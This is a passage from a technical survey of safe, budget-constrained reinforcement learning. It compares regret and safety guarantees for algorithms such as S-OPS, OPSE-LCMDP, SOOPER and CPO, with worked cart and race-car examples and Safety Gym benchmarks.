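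Yu and colleagues reduce the increase again in DOPE+. The earlier analysis allows the future cost to vary by its full range H at every step. This is too cautious because the steps all contribute to one total, whose variance cannot exceed H², so chance cannot have its largest effect at every step. Accounting for this replaces a factor of 2H in the main term with 8√H. The new factor is smaller only for episodes of more than 16 steps, but for the race car's 600 steps it is 196 instead of 1,200. DOPE+ also adds other terms, so the gain in practice is smaller than this comparison suggests.

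### Mixing a candidate with the baseline

S-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, runs new policies before it can show that they are feasible. In each episode, it chooses a candidate that would meet the budget if the costs were at the low end of their error bars. It then computes an upper estimate w of the candidate's expected cost. If w is above the budget, a coin toss at the start of the episode decides between the baseline and the candidate. With b for the baseline's expected cost,

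probability of running the baseline = (w − d) / (w − b)

Suppose the budget is 10, the baseline costs 8, and the upper estimate of the candidate's cost is 11. The baseline's probability is then (11 − 10)/(11 − 8), or 1/3. The expected cost is at most 1/3 × 8 + 2/3 × 11 = 10, which equals the budget.

This guarantee averages over the coin flip. The candidate runs with probability 2/3, and the expected cost of an episode that runs it may be as high as 11. The mixture is still feasible because a budget on expected cost averages over all the randomness in a policy, including the coin flip. An engineer who wants the candidate to be feasible by itself has to wait until w is at most 10, at which point the coin is no longer needed.

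Mixing is useful when the agent can learn nothing from safe actions. The cart that loses its grip beyond 0.7 can move 0.836 in about one episode in 13 and 0.7 in the rest. Even if θ were 0.2, so that the longer move passed the edge 64 per cent of the time, the expected cost would stay within 0.05. The agent learns about θ from the longer moves, and as its upper estimate falls, it can make them more often. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, S-OPS runs its candidate with probability at least ξ/H, so it never stops learning about the candidate.

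### Why a small margin is expensive

The baseline's margin limits how much reward the agent can earn while it is uncertain. Suppose the error bars add an amount ε to the estimated cost of every policy. The best feasible policy π* may use the whole budget, so its raised cost can be d + ε, which fails the test. The agent can still prove the safety of a mixture that runs π* with probability α and the baseline otherwise, provided that

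(1 − α)(d − ξ) + αd + ε ≤ d

This simplifies to α ≤ 1 − ε/ξ. If ε = 0.5, the mixture can run π* up to three quarters of the time when the margin ξ is 2, but not at all when ξ is 0.5.

The mixture's return falls short of the best return by ε/ξ times the difference in return between π* and the baseline. That difference is at most H, so the loss is at most Hε/ξ. As data accumulate, ε shrinks to roughly C/√k by episode k, for some constant C, so the total loss over K episodes is at most about 2CH√K/ξ. The regret bound therefore grows like √K, as on the track, but it is also divided by the margin ξ.

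The agent doesn't know π* and never computes this mixture, which is used only to prove that a good policy passes the test. The proof also requires the mixture's raised return to be at least the real return of π*, which is why the reward increase in OptPess-LP contains a term proportional to 1/ξ. The agent's chosen policy has a raised return at least as high as the mixture's, so its real return falls short of that of π* by no more than the increase it received.

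In a particular problem, the margin can have a much weaker effect. For the cart whose baseline is to stay put and then move 1, the argument above bounds the loss at nearly 17 units of return per unit of error in the cost, which is also the earlier bound on the multiplier. For small errors, the actual rate is the multiplier itself, 0.97. In simulations, Bura and colleagues likewise found that less cautious baselines reduced regret, but not by much.

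### How quickly a safe learner can improve

The table gives the part of each regret bound that grows with K, leaving out logarithms. For MA-OPS, it also includes a term that does not grow with K. S-OPS and MA-OPS allow the rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, while the other algorithms assume fixed average rewards.

| Algorithm | Order of the regret bound |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (2021) | H³ √(N³MK) / ξ |
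| DOPE (2021) | H³ N √(MK) / ξ |
| DOPE+ (2024) | H^2.5 N √(MK) / ξ |
| S-OPS, original analysis (2024) | H⁴ N √(MK) / min(ξ, ξ²) |
| S-OPS, later analysis (2026) | H³ N √(MK) / ξ |
| MA-OPS (2026) | H³ N √(MK) / ξ_max + H⁵ N³ M / (ξ ξ_max) |

When there is no budget, the least regret that any algorithm can guarantee is of order H^1.5 √(NMK). If the margin is a fixed fraction of H, Yu and colleagues' bound for DOPE+ is larger by a factor of only √N, which is 10 for a problem with 100 states.

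Zuo and Stradi give the later analysis of S-OPS in the paper that introduces MA-OPS. The original proof counted the full error in the candidate's cost in every episode, even when S-OPS almost never ran the candidate. Zuo and Stradi multiply the error by the probability that S-OPS runs the candidate. This probability is low when the candidate's cost is very uncertain, so the error adds little, and the ξ² disappears from the bound.

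MA-OPS replaces the baseline. If the budget is 10 and a candidate policy has an estimated cost of 11, a baseline with a cost of 9.9 must run 91 per cent of the time, but one with a cost of 6 needs to run only 20 per cent of the time. The learner therefore benefits from using some episodes to find a policy whose cost is well below the budget, even if its reward is low.

In this search, the algorithm computes an optimistic estimate of ξ_max, the largest margin any policy attains, and finds a policy that would attain that estimate. It also computes a cautious estimate of that policy's margin. It explores by mixing each new policy with the original baseline, so every episode stays within the budget, until it has a baseline whose margin is certainly at least half the optimistic estimate. Then it runs S-OPS with the best baseline found.

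If ξ is 0.1 and ξ_max is 4, this makes the part of the bound that grows with K 40 times smaller. In exchange, the bound includes the second term, which covers the search and is about 2.5 × 10¹² for 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions. An agent cannot lose more than 10 per episode, so the bound guarantees nothing for the first 250 billion episodes. The theorem does not guarantee a shorter search, though the search may be much shorter in practice.

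Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays within the budget in every episode can guarantee a regret of lower order than

√K/ξ_max + 1/(ξ ξ_max)

The upper bound matches the lower bound in its dependence on K, ξ and ξ_max, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds even for one-step problems with three actions, so it does not show how regret must depend on the numbers of states and steps.

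The first term arises because the agent cannot tell whether a good action is exactly on budget or slightly over it. Suppose K is 10,000, ξ_max is 0.1, and the action's expected cost is either d or d + 0.01. Even after 10,000 noisy observations, the agent cannot reliably distinguish the two cases. To be safe in the second case, it must choose less rewarding actions about a tenth of the time. It must therefore do the same in the first case, where it needlessly loses about 0.1 in reward per episode, or 1,000 in total, which equals √K/ξ_max.

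To illustrate the second term, suppose the baseline has a margin of 0.01 and two other actions earn more reward, one with a margin of 0.1 and the other over budget. Until the agent knows which is which, it can choose them with a total probability of only about ξ/ξ_max = 0.1. Their costs differ by only about 0.1 and the observations are noisy, so telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ξ_max² = 100 tries. That requires about 1,000 episodes, most of which earn only the baseline's return.

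### Learning without a baseline

Without a baseline, the learner has to accept some violations at the start, but it can limit their total. Liu and colleagues propose a second algorithm, which assumes that some policy has a cost of at most d − ξ but doesn't require knowing which one. It uses a multiplier and aims for a budget of d − ε_k, where ε_k shrinks roughly like 1/√k. Later episodes therefore tend to stay below the real budget and offset the early excess, which keeps the total violation below a constant however long training lasts. The total is a signed sum, though, so this offset doesn't undo the harm in the early episodes.

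Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, tighten the budget in the same way. Before each episode, their algorithm draws a random model from those plausible given the data and plans as if it were true. They bound the average signed violation by a constant, but the average is over the models the engineer considered possible beforehand, so the violation under the actual model can be larger.

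Such constants can be large. With 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions and a margin of 5, the bound of Kalagarla and colleagues allows as much violation as 4 million episodes that each exceed the budget by the largest possible amount, before counting constant and logarithmic factors.

Stradi and colleagues instead let the learner find its own baseline. Their algorithm CV-OPS runs two learning procedures against each other, one choosing policies that reduce the violation and the other finding the constraint that those policies violate most. After a number of episodes that does not depend on K, CV-OPS has a policy with a positive margin and continues with S-OPS. Its guarantee bounds the total excess without letting safe episodes offset harmful ones, but the bound is of order 1/ξ_max⁴, so halving ξ_max makes the bound 16 times as large.

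### The restriction to finite spaces

OptPess-LP, DOPE, DOPE+, S-OPS and MA-OPS all assume finite sets of states and actions. They keep a separate count for each state and action, and their regret bounds grow at least in proportion to the number of states. With continuous states, the agent would almost never return to the same state, so nearly every count would stay at 0 or 1 and the error bars would never shrink. The cart could learn on a continuous track only because one number, θ, described the unknown part of its movement everywhere, so each landing improved the prediction for every other move. OPSE-LCMDP, from *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, and SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, make more general assumptions that also let experience in one state improve predictions in others.

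## What makes the guarantees carry over to continuous states and actions?

Exact states almost never recur in a continuous space, so an engineer could divide the space into cells and count visits to each cell. But if the state and action together have eight coordinates and each is cut into ten intervals, there are 10⁸ cells. At 60 steps a second, a car would need about 19 days of driving to visit every cell, even if it never entered the same one twice. Halving the width of the cells would multiply their number by 256.

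Counting is slow because it estimates each cell separately. A learner can do better only if it assumes structure that lets an observation in one place improve predictions in others. The safety guarantees for large problems assume either that the transition kernel is a weighted sum with known weights or that the equation of motion is smooth.

### Kernels that are linear in known features

A *feature map* φ gives a list of m numbers for every state and action. In a linear model, the agent knows φ, and the transition kernel has the form

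P_h(B|s,a) = φ₁(s,a) G_{h,1}(B) + … + φ_m(s,a) G_{h,m}(B)

where the G's are unknown measures. The reward and cost are also weighted sums of the same features. Suppose, for example, that a car either grips or skids, and that the engineer knows how the chance of each depends on speed and steering. These two chances are the features, and the G's describe where the car ends up in each case. Every skid then teaches the agent about all other skids.

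For any function V of the next state, the average of V under P_h(·|s,a) equals φ(s,a)·w for some list w of m numbers. The agent can therefore estimate future reward and cost by fitting m numbers per step to its data, without learning the G's in full.

The assumption is stronger than it looks because the G's cannot depend on the current state. A skidding car, for example, would have to end up in the same places wherever the skid began. The cart does not fit the model either, although its equation of motion, s′ = s + a + w, is linear. Its next position has a Gaussian distribution centred on s + a, and no finite list of measures can be combined to produce Gaussians with every possible centre. More features give a closer approximation, but the guarantees weaken as m grows.

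The agent's uncertainty about a state and action is

u(s,a) = √(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a)), where Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over past visits

If every state-action pair has its own feature, Λ counts visits, and u is 1/√(1 + n) after n visits to the pair. When pairs share features, a visit to one also reduces u for the others. Over K visits, the sum of u² is at most about 2m ln K, however many states there are. So u can exceed a level ε at most about 2m ln(K)/ε² times, and the sum of u is at most of order √(mK ln K), which leads to a regret bound proportional to √K.

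### OPSE-LCMDP

OPSE-LCMDP, from *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, was the first algorithm for linear models to combine slowly growing regret with no violation in any episode. In terms of costs, it prepares each episode as follows:

1. It uses the uncertainty u to make optimistic estimates of return and pessimistic estimates of cost.
2. For a penalty weight λ, it builds a policy backwards from step H. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(score/κ), where κ is small and the score is the optimistic return, plus an exploration bonus, minus λ times the pessimistic cost.
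3. If even the largest permitted λ gives a policy whose pessimistic cost is over budget, it runs the baseline.
4. If λ = 0 gives a policy within the budget, it runs that policy.
5. Otherwise it repeatedly halves the range between a weight that fails the test and one that passes, and runs the policy for the passing end.

Like the multiplier methods, this approach searches for the right penalty weight, but it does so inside the model before the episode starts, so the real system never goes through the swings between cautious and reckless policies that the multiplier update can cause.

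The exponential rule in step 2 makes the search possible because its probabilities change continuously with λ. If the policy always took the highest-scoring action, it could switch actions abruptly at some λ, making the estimated cost jump past the budget. The probabilities may still change very steeply under the exponential rule, since the proof allows the estimated cost to change by up to (KH)^H times the change in λ. Halving can still handle this, and for 10 steps and a million episodes, about 230 halvings are enough, ignoring constants. An earlier algorithm by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff needed computation of order K^H, which is 10⁶⁰ here, and still violated the constraint by a total of order √K.

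If the estimates were exact, a larger λ would never make the policy less safe, but with estimates from data, the cost may not fall steadily as λ rises. The proof handles this by bounding the estimated cost between the true costs of two related problems. It then shows that the largest λ passes the test whenever the agent is certain enough about the baseline. The agent runs the baseline in at most about m³H⁴ ln(KH/δ)/ξ² episodes, because there is a limit on how often u can be large.

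With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy is feasible and the regret is at most of order

H²√(m³K) + m³H⁴/ξ² + H⁴√(m⁵K)/ξ

leaving out logarithms. The first term is the regret of a standard learner for the same model without a budget, and the other two are the price of safety. Even with only 10 features, 10 steps and a margin of 5, the last term falls below the largest possible loss only after about 4 billion episodes.

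The bound does not depend on the number of states. The theorem formally requires a finite state set, but that set could be a grid of any fineness, provided the linear model holds on it. The action set must also be finite, but its size affects the regret only logarithmically, so dividing steering and throttle into 100 values each would add little regret. But the algorithm has to score every action in each state it considers. A robot arm with eight motors and ten settings for each has 10⁸ actions, so discretizing the actions can bring back the large number of cells that the features avoid for states. The analysis also assumes known rewards and costs, a single budget and a fixed starting state. With several budgets, λ becomes a list of weights, which can't be found by repeatedly halving a range.

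### Continuous actions under a limit at every step

Roknilamouki and colleagues allow continuous actions and infinitely many states in a linear model, but replace the budget with the limit c_h(s,a) ≤ τ at every step. This makes safety much easier to check, because the limit applies only to the cost of the current action, while an action's effect on a budget depends on everything that happens later in the episode.

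The learner has a known zero-cost action in every state. If the known safe action instead costs τ₀, then τₒ is subtracted from the limit, so τ is the margin between the limit and the safe action's cost. The learner estimates the cost of other actions from how far their features are from those of the safe action. It then takes the action with the highest optimistic estimated value among those whose pessimistic estimated cost is at most τ.

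The proof also needs a condition on the shape of the available actions. In the simpler version, each state's features are *star-convex* around the safe action, meaning that every point on the line segment between the safe action's features and any other action's features corresponds to an available action. If the learner cannot yet prove that the best action is safe, it can choose an action whose features lie partway between those of the safe action and the best one. The regret is of order (1 + 1/τ) √(ln(1/τ) m³H⁴K), ignoring other logarithmic factors.

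Star-convexity fails in a common driving situation. A car at a junction can wait for an oncoming vehicle or accelerate hard to merge ahead of it, but any speed in between causes a collision. Suppose the available speeds run from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, and the learner estimates that the safe limit is just above 2/3. If the estimate drops to just below 2/3, the learner's best speed falls from about 2/3 to 1/3. Such jumps break the usual proof, which requires a finite list of functions that approximates every value function the learner might compute. Roknilamouki and colleagues show that in an example of this kind the list needs at least as many functions as there are states, so it would be infinite with continuous states.

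They found the same difficulty in an earlier proof by Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021). That proof used a list designed for a fixed set of actions, but the learner's safe set changes with the data. They repaired the proof for star-convex features, but the repair adds the factor √ln(1/τ).

For sets with gaps, the guarantees rely on two other assumptions. All features within a small distance of the safe action must be available, and an action close to the limit must have available neighbours in the direction of the safe action. The learner first tries random actions very near the safe one, which are certain to stay within the limit. Once its cost estimates are accurate enough, small changes in them no longer cause large changes in the safe set.

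The requirement on nearby features is hard to meet with few controls. Because probabilities add up to one, the feature vectors lie on a flat surface of m − 1 dimensions, where m is the number of features. The feature vectors of actions near the safe one must fill a ball in that surface. If the features vary smoothly with the action, a car with only steering and throttle can fill at most two dimensions, so the model can have at most three features.

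### Predicting smooth dynamics

Instead of assuming known features, an engineer can assume that f(s,a), the predictable part of the equation of motion, is smooth. The weakest useful version is *Lipschitz continuity*, under which the values of f at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Each observation then limits the values f can take nearby. But with eight coordinates the agent still needs data close to every point, and the number of observations it needs again grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

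Stronger smoothness assumptions use a *covariance kernel* k(x,x′), which measures how similar f should be at two inputs x and x′. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with a transition kernel.) Here x stands for a state and an action together. A common choice is

k(x,x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

so inputs much closer than the length ℓ should give similar results. A *Gaussian process* uses k to turn data into a prediction and an uncertainty u(x) at every input. With measurement noise of 0.1, for instance, u starts at 1 everywhere. One observation reduces it to 0.10 at the same input, 0.48 at a distance of ℓ/2 and 0.80 at a distance of ℓ, but hardly at all at 2ℓ.

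The guarantee assumes that f belongs to the set of functions that can be built from the kernel, called its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, and that a measure of f's roughness is at most a known number B. Under these assumptions, Wendl and colleagues use a result of Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true f lies within β_k u_k(x) of the prediction at every input x after every episode k. The factor β_k depends on B, the noise and how much can be learned from the data.

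### Information gain and regret without a budget

The *information gain* Γ measures how much a given number of observations can teach about f. For inputs x₁, …, x_T, let G be the table of all values k(x_i,x_j). Then

Γ_T = the largest possible value of ½ ln det(I + G/σ²)

over all choices of T inputs, where σ is the noise. With σ = 0.1 and k(x,x) = 1, one observation gives ½ ln 101 ≈ 2.3. A second observation of the same input raises this only to 2.65, but a second observation far away raises it to 4.6. If Γ grows slowly, the agent soon reaches a point where nothing it could observe would surprise it much.

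Without a budget, this leads to a regret bound. If the prediction of the next state is off by e, the predicted Gaussian shifts by e, which changes the probability of any event by at most about 0.4e/σ. The later reward is at most H times the largest reward per step, so each step's error changes the expected return by at most a constant times e/σ. An optimistic learner therefore loses at most a constant times β_k Σ u_k in episode k, where the sum runs over the steps. The sum of u² over all the data is at most a constant times Γ, and β_k grows roughly like √Γ, so the total regret over K episodes is of order Γ√K.

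The noise helps by spreading out the next states, so that errors add up instead of multiplying. Without noise, a Lipschitz constant of 1.1 allows an initial error to grow by a factor of 1.1⁶⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁴, over the race car's 600 steps. However, the bound divides by σ, so it becomes useless as σ approaches zero.

### Learning with a safe policy in reserve

A budget makes the problem harder because the agent cannot always go where it is most uncertain. According to Wendl and colleagues, earlier methods for smooth dynamics usually explored first and optimised later. ActSafe (As and colleagues, 2025), for example, first ignores reward and enlarges the set of policies that meet the budget under every plausible model. It then searches that set for the best policy.

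Wendl and colleagues pursue both aims at once with their method SOOPER, which relies on a cautious *prior policy* that has the same role as the baseline. OPSE-LCMDP decides before an episode whether to run its baseline, but SOOPER can switch to the prior policy partway through.

To decide when to switch, it needs to know how much the prior policy might cost from any point onwards. The exact worst case would require a search over every equation of motion in the confidence set. SOOPER instead simulates its average model and adds a penalty to the cost of each step:

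Q̄(s,a) = expected discounted total of c + λ_p u_k, after taking a in s and then following the prior policy

With λ_p large enough, Q̄ is at least the true cost of doing so. Each episode then runs as follows:

1. The new policy proposes an action a_t.
2. The agent adds the discounted cost it has already incurred to γᵗ Q̄(s_t,a_t), the most that taking a_t and then switching could add on average.
3. If the sum is below the budget d, it takes the action.
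4. Otherwise it switches to the prior policy. The safety proof makes this switch permanent for the rest of the run.

Between episodes, the agent trains the new policy in simulation. The simulated run ends wherever the check would trigger the switch, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that point. With this reward, the agent avoids the switch only if it can earn more by continuing with the new policy. If the final reward were zero, the agent would avoid the switch even where switching was best.

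This simulated problem has no constraint, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. A bonus proportional to u_k rewards visits to uncertain places. One part of the bonus covers errors in the predicted return. The other covers reward lost through unnecessary switches and encourages the agent to collect data that makes Q̄ less pessimistic.

### The two theorems and their assumptions

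Wendl and colleagues state a safety theorem and a regret theorem. The safety theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode has an expected discounted cost of at most d. The regret theorem is that the total regret over K episodes is at most of order Γ^3.5 √K, where Γ is evaluated at K ln K observations. Both theorems are about infinite discounted runs, which the experimenter cuts off after finitely many steps.

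The theorems require the following:

- The noise is additive, independent and Gaussian with the same variance σ² at every step. Wendl and colleagues note that a wider class of light-tailed noise would also do.
- The dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous with known constants, and reward and cost are bounded.
- Each component of f has roughness at most B under a bounded covariance kernel, and the agent knows B.
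- The confidence set contains the true f throughout training.
- The prior policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.
- From every state, the prior policy has an expected cost no higher than that of the best feasible policy.
- The prior policy adds Gaussian randomness to its actions, cut off at the limits of the action set.
- The best feasible policy has an expected cost strictly below d, and its action probabilities have a density of at most some number p_max.

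The safety proof uses the prior policy's cost from each starting state, so it is not enough for that policy to meet the budget d on average. Suppose its cost is 1.6d from half of the starts and 0.4d from the rest, which averages to d. The check would let the new policy incur a cost of up to d from the low-cost starts, which could raise the average to 1.3d.

The comparison with the best policy also needs a strong assumption, because it covers states that the prior policy never normally visits. For example, suppose the budget is 0.2 and the prior policy always turns back on a narrow bridge. If turning back from the middle has an expected cost of 0.3 and driving on has an expected cost of 0.05, the agent never crosses, even once it knows the bridge perfectly, because switching to the prior policy in the middle would exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption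 SOOPER converges only to the best policy that always lets it switch to the prior policy within the budget.

The two conditions on randomness matter only for regret. When the agent switches, it does not observe what the best policy's action would have done. The proof relies on the prior policy to choose similar actions by chance now and then. This brings in a factor of

p_max (2πσ_a²)^(n_a/2) exp(D²/(2σ_a²))

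where σ_a is the standard deviation of the prior policy's actions, n_a their number of coordinates and D the diameter of the action set. If steering and throttle each run from −1 to 1, then D² = 8. For σ_a = 0.5 the exponential is about 9 million, and for σ_a = 0.1 it is more than 10¹⁷³. The limit p_max also excludes deterministic policies from the comparison, including the cart's best policy.

An undiscounted budget over H steps does not quite fit these assumptions, because the earlier conversion puts the step number into the state, and the step number has no Gaussian noise. Since the agent knows exactly how the step number advances, a separate proof may not be difficult.

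### Real costs and expected costs

The check in step 2 uses the cost that the agent has incurred in the current run. When the dynamics are random, the check is not enough to keep the *expected* cost within the budget, even if the agent knows the dynamics perfectly.

The slow run through the gap between the tyres has a 1 in 10 chance of a hit, which has a cost of 2, and the budget is 0.5. Suppose the course has ten such gaps in a row, the prior policy drives round them at no cost, and discounting is negligible. At the first gap, the check adds a past cost of 0 to an expected cost of 0.2. The total is within the budget, so the car goes through. If it avoids a hit, the past cost is still 0 and the check has the same result at the next gap. The car therefore continues until its first hit, then switches to the prior policy. It hits a tyre in 65 per cent of runs, so its expected cost is 1.3, more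 than twice the budget.

The proof bounds the cost of a run that switches at step t by the forecast from the step before. That forecast is an average over all the states the car might reach next, but the car switches in exactly those runs where the next state turned out badly. The safety theorem therefore seems to need a further condition. The theorem holds if the dynamics are deterministic. More generally, the expected cost can exceed d by at most the largest amount that a single step can raise the forecast above its average. For a car that runs at 60 steps a second, the forecast will usually rise gradually as a tyre gets closer, which gives the prior policy time to take over, but a sudden loss of grip is more dangerous because it can raise the forecast sharply in one step.

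The agent could avoid the problem by deducting from its budget the expected cost that each risk adds, whether or not a hit occurs. Each gap adds 0.2 compared with the prior policy, so the agent would drive through two gaps and then switch, with an expected cost of 0.4.

Using real costs can also make the check too strict. In the earlier example, an episode starts on rough ground at a cost of 1 or on smooth ground at no cost. The agent can then stay or go, and going brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. With a budget of 1.1, it could go in 60 per cent of episodes. The check allows it to go only after a smooth start, so it earns an average of 0.5 per episode instead of 0.6, and its regret grows in proportion to K. The regret proof excludes such cases by assuming that the best policy keeps some budget in reserve after every possible history, which an average cost below d does not guarantee.

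### How smooth must the dynamics be?

The regret theorem is useful only if Γ^3.5 √K grows more slowly than K, which depends on the covariance kernel. *Matérn* kernels have a parameter ν that sets how smooth f must be. For n coordinates of state and action, their information gain grows like K^(n/(2ν+n)), leaving out logarithms. The bound is then sublinear only if

3.5 n/(2ν + n) < 1/2, or ν > 3n

This condition comes from combining the theorem's exponent with the known growth rate; Wendl and colleagues do not include it in their theorem.

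| Covariance kernel | Growth of Γ | Γ√K is sublinear (no budget) | Γ^3.5 √K is sublinear (SOOPER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | n ln K | always | always |
| squared exponential, as above | (ln K)^(n+1) | always | always |
| Matérn | K^(n/(2ν+n)) | if ν > n/2 | if ν > 3n |

The race car has n = 6 (two position coordinates, heading, speed, steering and throttle), so ν must be above 18. Functions this smooth have more than 21 derivatives. Engineers often choose ν = 1.5 or 2.5, which would be too small even for a single coordinate. When a real car bounces off a tyre, its speed changes almost instantly, so its dynamics are hardly smooth at that point.

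The squared exponential kernel always passes the test, but its functions are even smoother, and the logarithmic factors in its bound can be large. For n = 6, the bound contains (ln K)^24.5, which √K overtakes only after more than 10¹⁰⁰ episodes. SOOPER may learn faster than this upper bound suggests, but the theorem cannot explain good performance over a few hundred episodes.

Part of the exponent comes from making the method practical to compute. The penalty λ_p replaces the search for the worst model, and it grows like √Γ. Each time the proof swaps a simulated run for a real one, it introduces a factor of about this size. The bonus for reducing unnecessary switches ends up proportional to λ_p³, and so to Γ^1.5, before the proof sums the uncertainty over episodes.

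### What is still hard to compute

The λ_p in the safety theorem is very large and proportional to βγ/((1 − γ)σ). With γ = 0.99, β = 1, noise σ = 0.1 and four state coordinates, it is about 3,000 times the largest cost per step. The average uncertainty would have to fall to about 3 millionths to keep the total penalty below that cost. Until it did, the check would send the agent back to the prior policy for most of the run. With a smaller λ_p the agent explores, but the guarantee no longer holds.

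The theorems also assume exact solutions to problems that nobody can solve exactly on a continuous space. SOOPER must find the policy with the highest simulated return, and Q̄ must be at least the true cost for every state and action. In practice, Wendl and colleagues approximate both with neural networks. If a network underestimates Q̄ in an unfamiliar state, it can allow an action that the exact check would block. The final reward for switching requires another search over models, for the lowest return of the prior policy.

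Gaussian processes require more computation as data accumulate. A hundred ten-second runs of the race car produce 60,000 observations, and exact prediction then uses a table with 3.6 billion entries. Wendl and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with several neural networks trained on the same data, and use the disagreement between their predictions as u. This scales to much larger problems, but no theorem ensures that the true dynamics stay within a known multiple of that disagreement.

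The learner of Roknilamouki and colleagues has a similar difficulty, because at every step it must find the best action in a continuous set. The score it maximizes includes a bonus that grows with distance from familiar features in any direction, so the score can have many local maxima, and a program that climbs to the nearest one may miss the best action. In that case, the action it finds still meets the limit, because the learner tests safety separately, but the regret bound no longer applies. In SOOPER, the penalty on u likewise protects safety, but only if the estimate of Q̄ is high enough.

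## How well do the methods work in simulation and on real machines?

The theorems assume exact solutions, but working programs for continuous states and actions use neural networks and small approximate updates. Only experiments can show whether such a program stays within its budget.

### What the main methods do at each update

A multiplier method takes a small step that improves the penalised reward r − λc, then raises or lowers λ according to the measured cost. Chow and colleagues point out that the resulting policy is safe only asymptotically, with little assurance about the policies the agent uses during training. They add that the method is prone to numerical instability.

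Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep each new policy within the cost budget d. It estimates how return and cost respond to small changes in the policy's parameters and extrapolates both linearly. It then maximizes the predicted return while keeping the predicted cost at or below d and the new policy within a *trust region*, a small neighbourhood of the old policy where the linear predictions should be accurate.

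The cart with its edge at 1 and a budget of 0.05 shows how this can go wrong. Suppose its first move is currently 0.8, which passes the edge with probability 0.023. Near 0.8, each extra 0.01 of distance adds about 0.0054 to the probability, so a move of 0.85 is within budget according to the straight-line forecast. The real probability at 0.85 is nearly 0.07, because the curve steepens. The next update uses the steeper slope and brings the move back to about 0.837, which is very close to the budget. A smaller trust region would reduce the overshoot but slow down learning.

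Chow and colleagues describe CPO as scalable and safe during training, but say that its convergence is hard to analyse and that it is hard to combine with other learning algorithms. Dalal and colleagues say that CPO keeps the policy within the constraints in expectation, under some regularity assumptions.

CRPO uses no multiplier or forecast. At each update it estimates the cost of the current policy. If the cost exceeds the budget by more than a set tolerance, CRPO takes a step chosen only to lower cost; otherwise it takes one chosen only to raise reward. With steps of 0.01 and no tolerance, the cart would eventually alternate between moves of 0.83 and 0.84, which pass the edge with probabilities of 0.045 and 0.055. The method is simple and stays near the budget once it gets there, but about half of its late policies would be slightly over budget. Wendl and colleagues class it as a solver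 without safety guarantees during learning.

Chow and colleagues themselves start from a feasible baseline policy and use it to give every state s an allowance L(s) for the cost still to come. In each state, a new policy may choose only action probabilities for which

cost now + average allowance of the next state ≤ L(s)

For instance, if a state has an allowance of 3 and a cost of 1, the next states may have an average allowance of at most 2. Adding up these inequalities along an episode bounds the expected total cost by the starting allowance, which is at most d. The budget becomes a separate condition for each state, and every policy that meets the conditions is feasible, including those used during training. But the conditions may exclude the best policy unless the baseline is already close to it. On a two-dimensional planning benchmark, the method balanced cost and performance better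 than common alternatives.

Dalal and colleagues' filter corrects single actions and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. They first tried a more flexible network that took the action as an input, but finding a safe action required a numerical search at every step, which was slow, could stop at a poor solution and had more settings to tune. With the linear version, the correction takes three lines of code. They combined this filter with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, in simulated tasks where an object had to stay away from the boundaries of a region. The agent learned faster with the filter than without, and they report no violations after the initial data collection.

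SOOPER and ActSafe belong to another family of methods, which learn a *world model*. Neural networks predict the next state and, in SOOPER's practical version, also the reward and the cost. The agent trains largely on episodes generated by the model, where a crash does no harm, and uses real episodes to improve the predictions. Both methods are claimed to be safe throughout training with high probability, provided the model's error bounds hold.

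### Safety Gym and its budget

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019 to compare such methods on common tasks. It has three simulated robots: a point that moves and turns, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged walker. The tasks for each robot are to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box, and higher levels have more obstacles.

In the PointGoal tasks, the program places the robot, the goal and the obstacles at random before each episode. Wendl and colleagues define the robot's reward as how much closer it gets to the goal, plus 1 when it comes within 0.3 of the goal's centre. The goal then moves. At each step, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for touching a vase, 1 if a vase is moving faster than 0.05, and 1 for being inside a hazard zone. PointGoal2 has more obstacles than PointGoal1.

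Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, which later papers have often copied. A robot can therefore spend 25 steps inside a hazard zone in every episode and still count as safe. That budget is suitable for testing whether an algorithm can hold cost at a chosen level, but it would be strange for a machine that works near people.

In the 2019 experiments, multiplier methods kept the cost near the limit more reliably than CPO, whose approximations often left the cost above it. This was surprising because CPO has the stronger theory. However, the result describes only the policies at the end of training. All the agents started without a safe policy and exceeded the limit while they learned.

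Safety-Gymnasium, which appeared in 2023, rebuilt these tasks on newer software and added tasks with camera images and tasks with several agents. The Real-World RL suite instead adds safety constraints to standard simulated robots and lets the experimenter change their physics between training and testing.

### Do multiplier methods settle down?

A 2026 experiment measured how often a multiplier method is within its limit late in training. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, gave an agent no task reward. Its objective was to spread its visits as evenly as possible over states and actions, subject to a cost constraint. They compared a primal-dual method with their own method, which replaces the multiplier by a fixed quadratic penalty:

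objective − β · max(0, J_c(π) − d)²

In the go-or-stay problem, the budget is 0.5, and going earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. With a quadratic penalty of weight β, an agent that goes with probability p scores p − β · max(0, p − 0.5)², which is highest at p = 0.5 + 1/(2β). The agent therefore goes 55 per cent of the time with β = 10 and 50.5 per cent with β = 100. A linear penalty at the right weight gives every value of p the same score, whereas the quadratic penalty has a single best policy, slightly over budget. The quadratic penalty behaves differently because it applies to the policy's expected total cost and cannot be split into separate penalties for each step.

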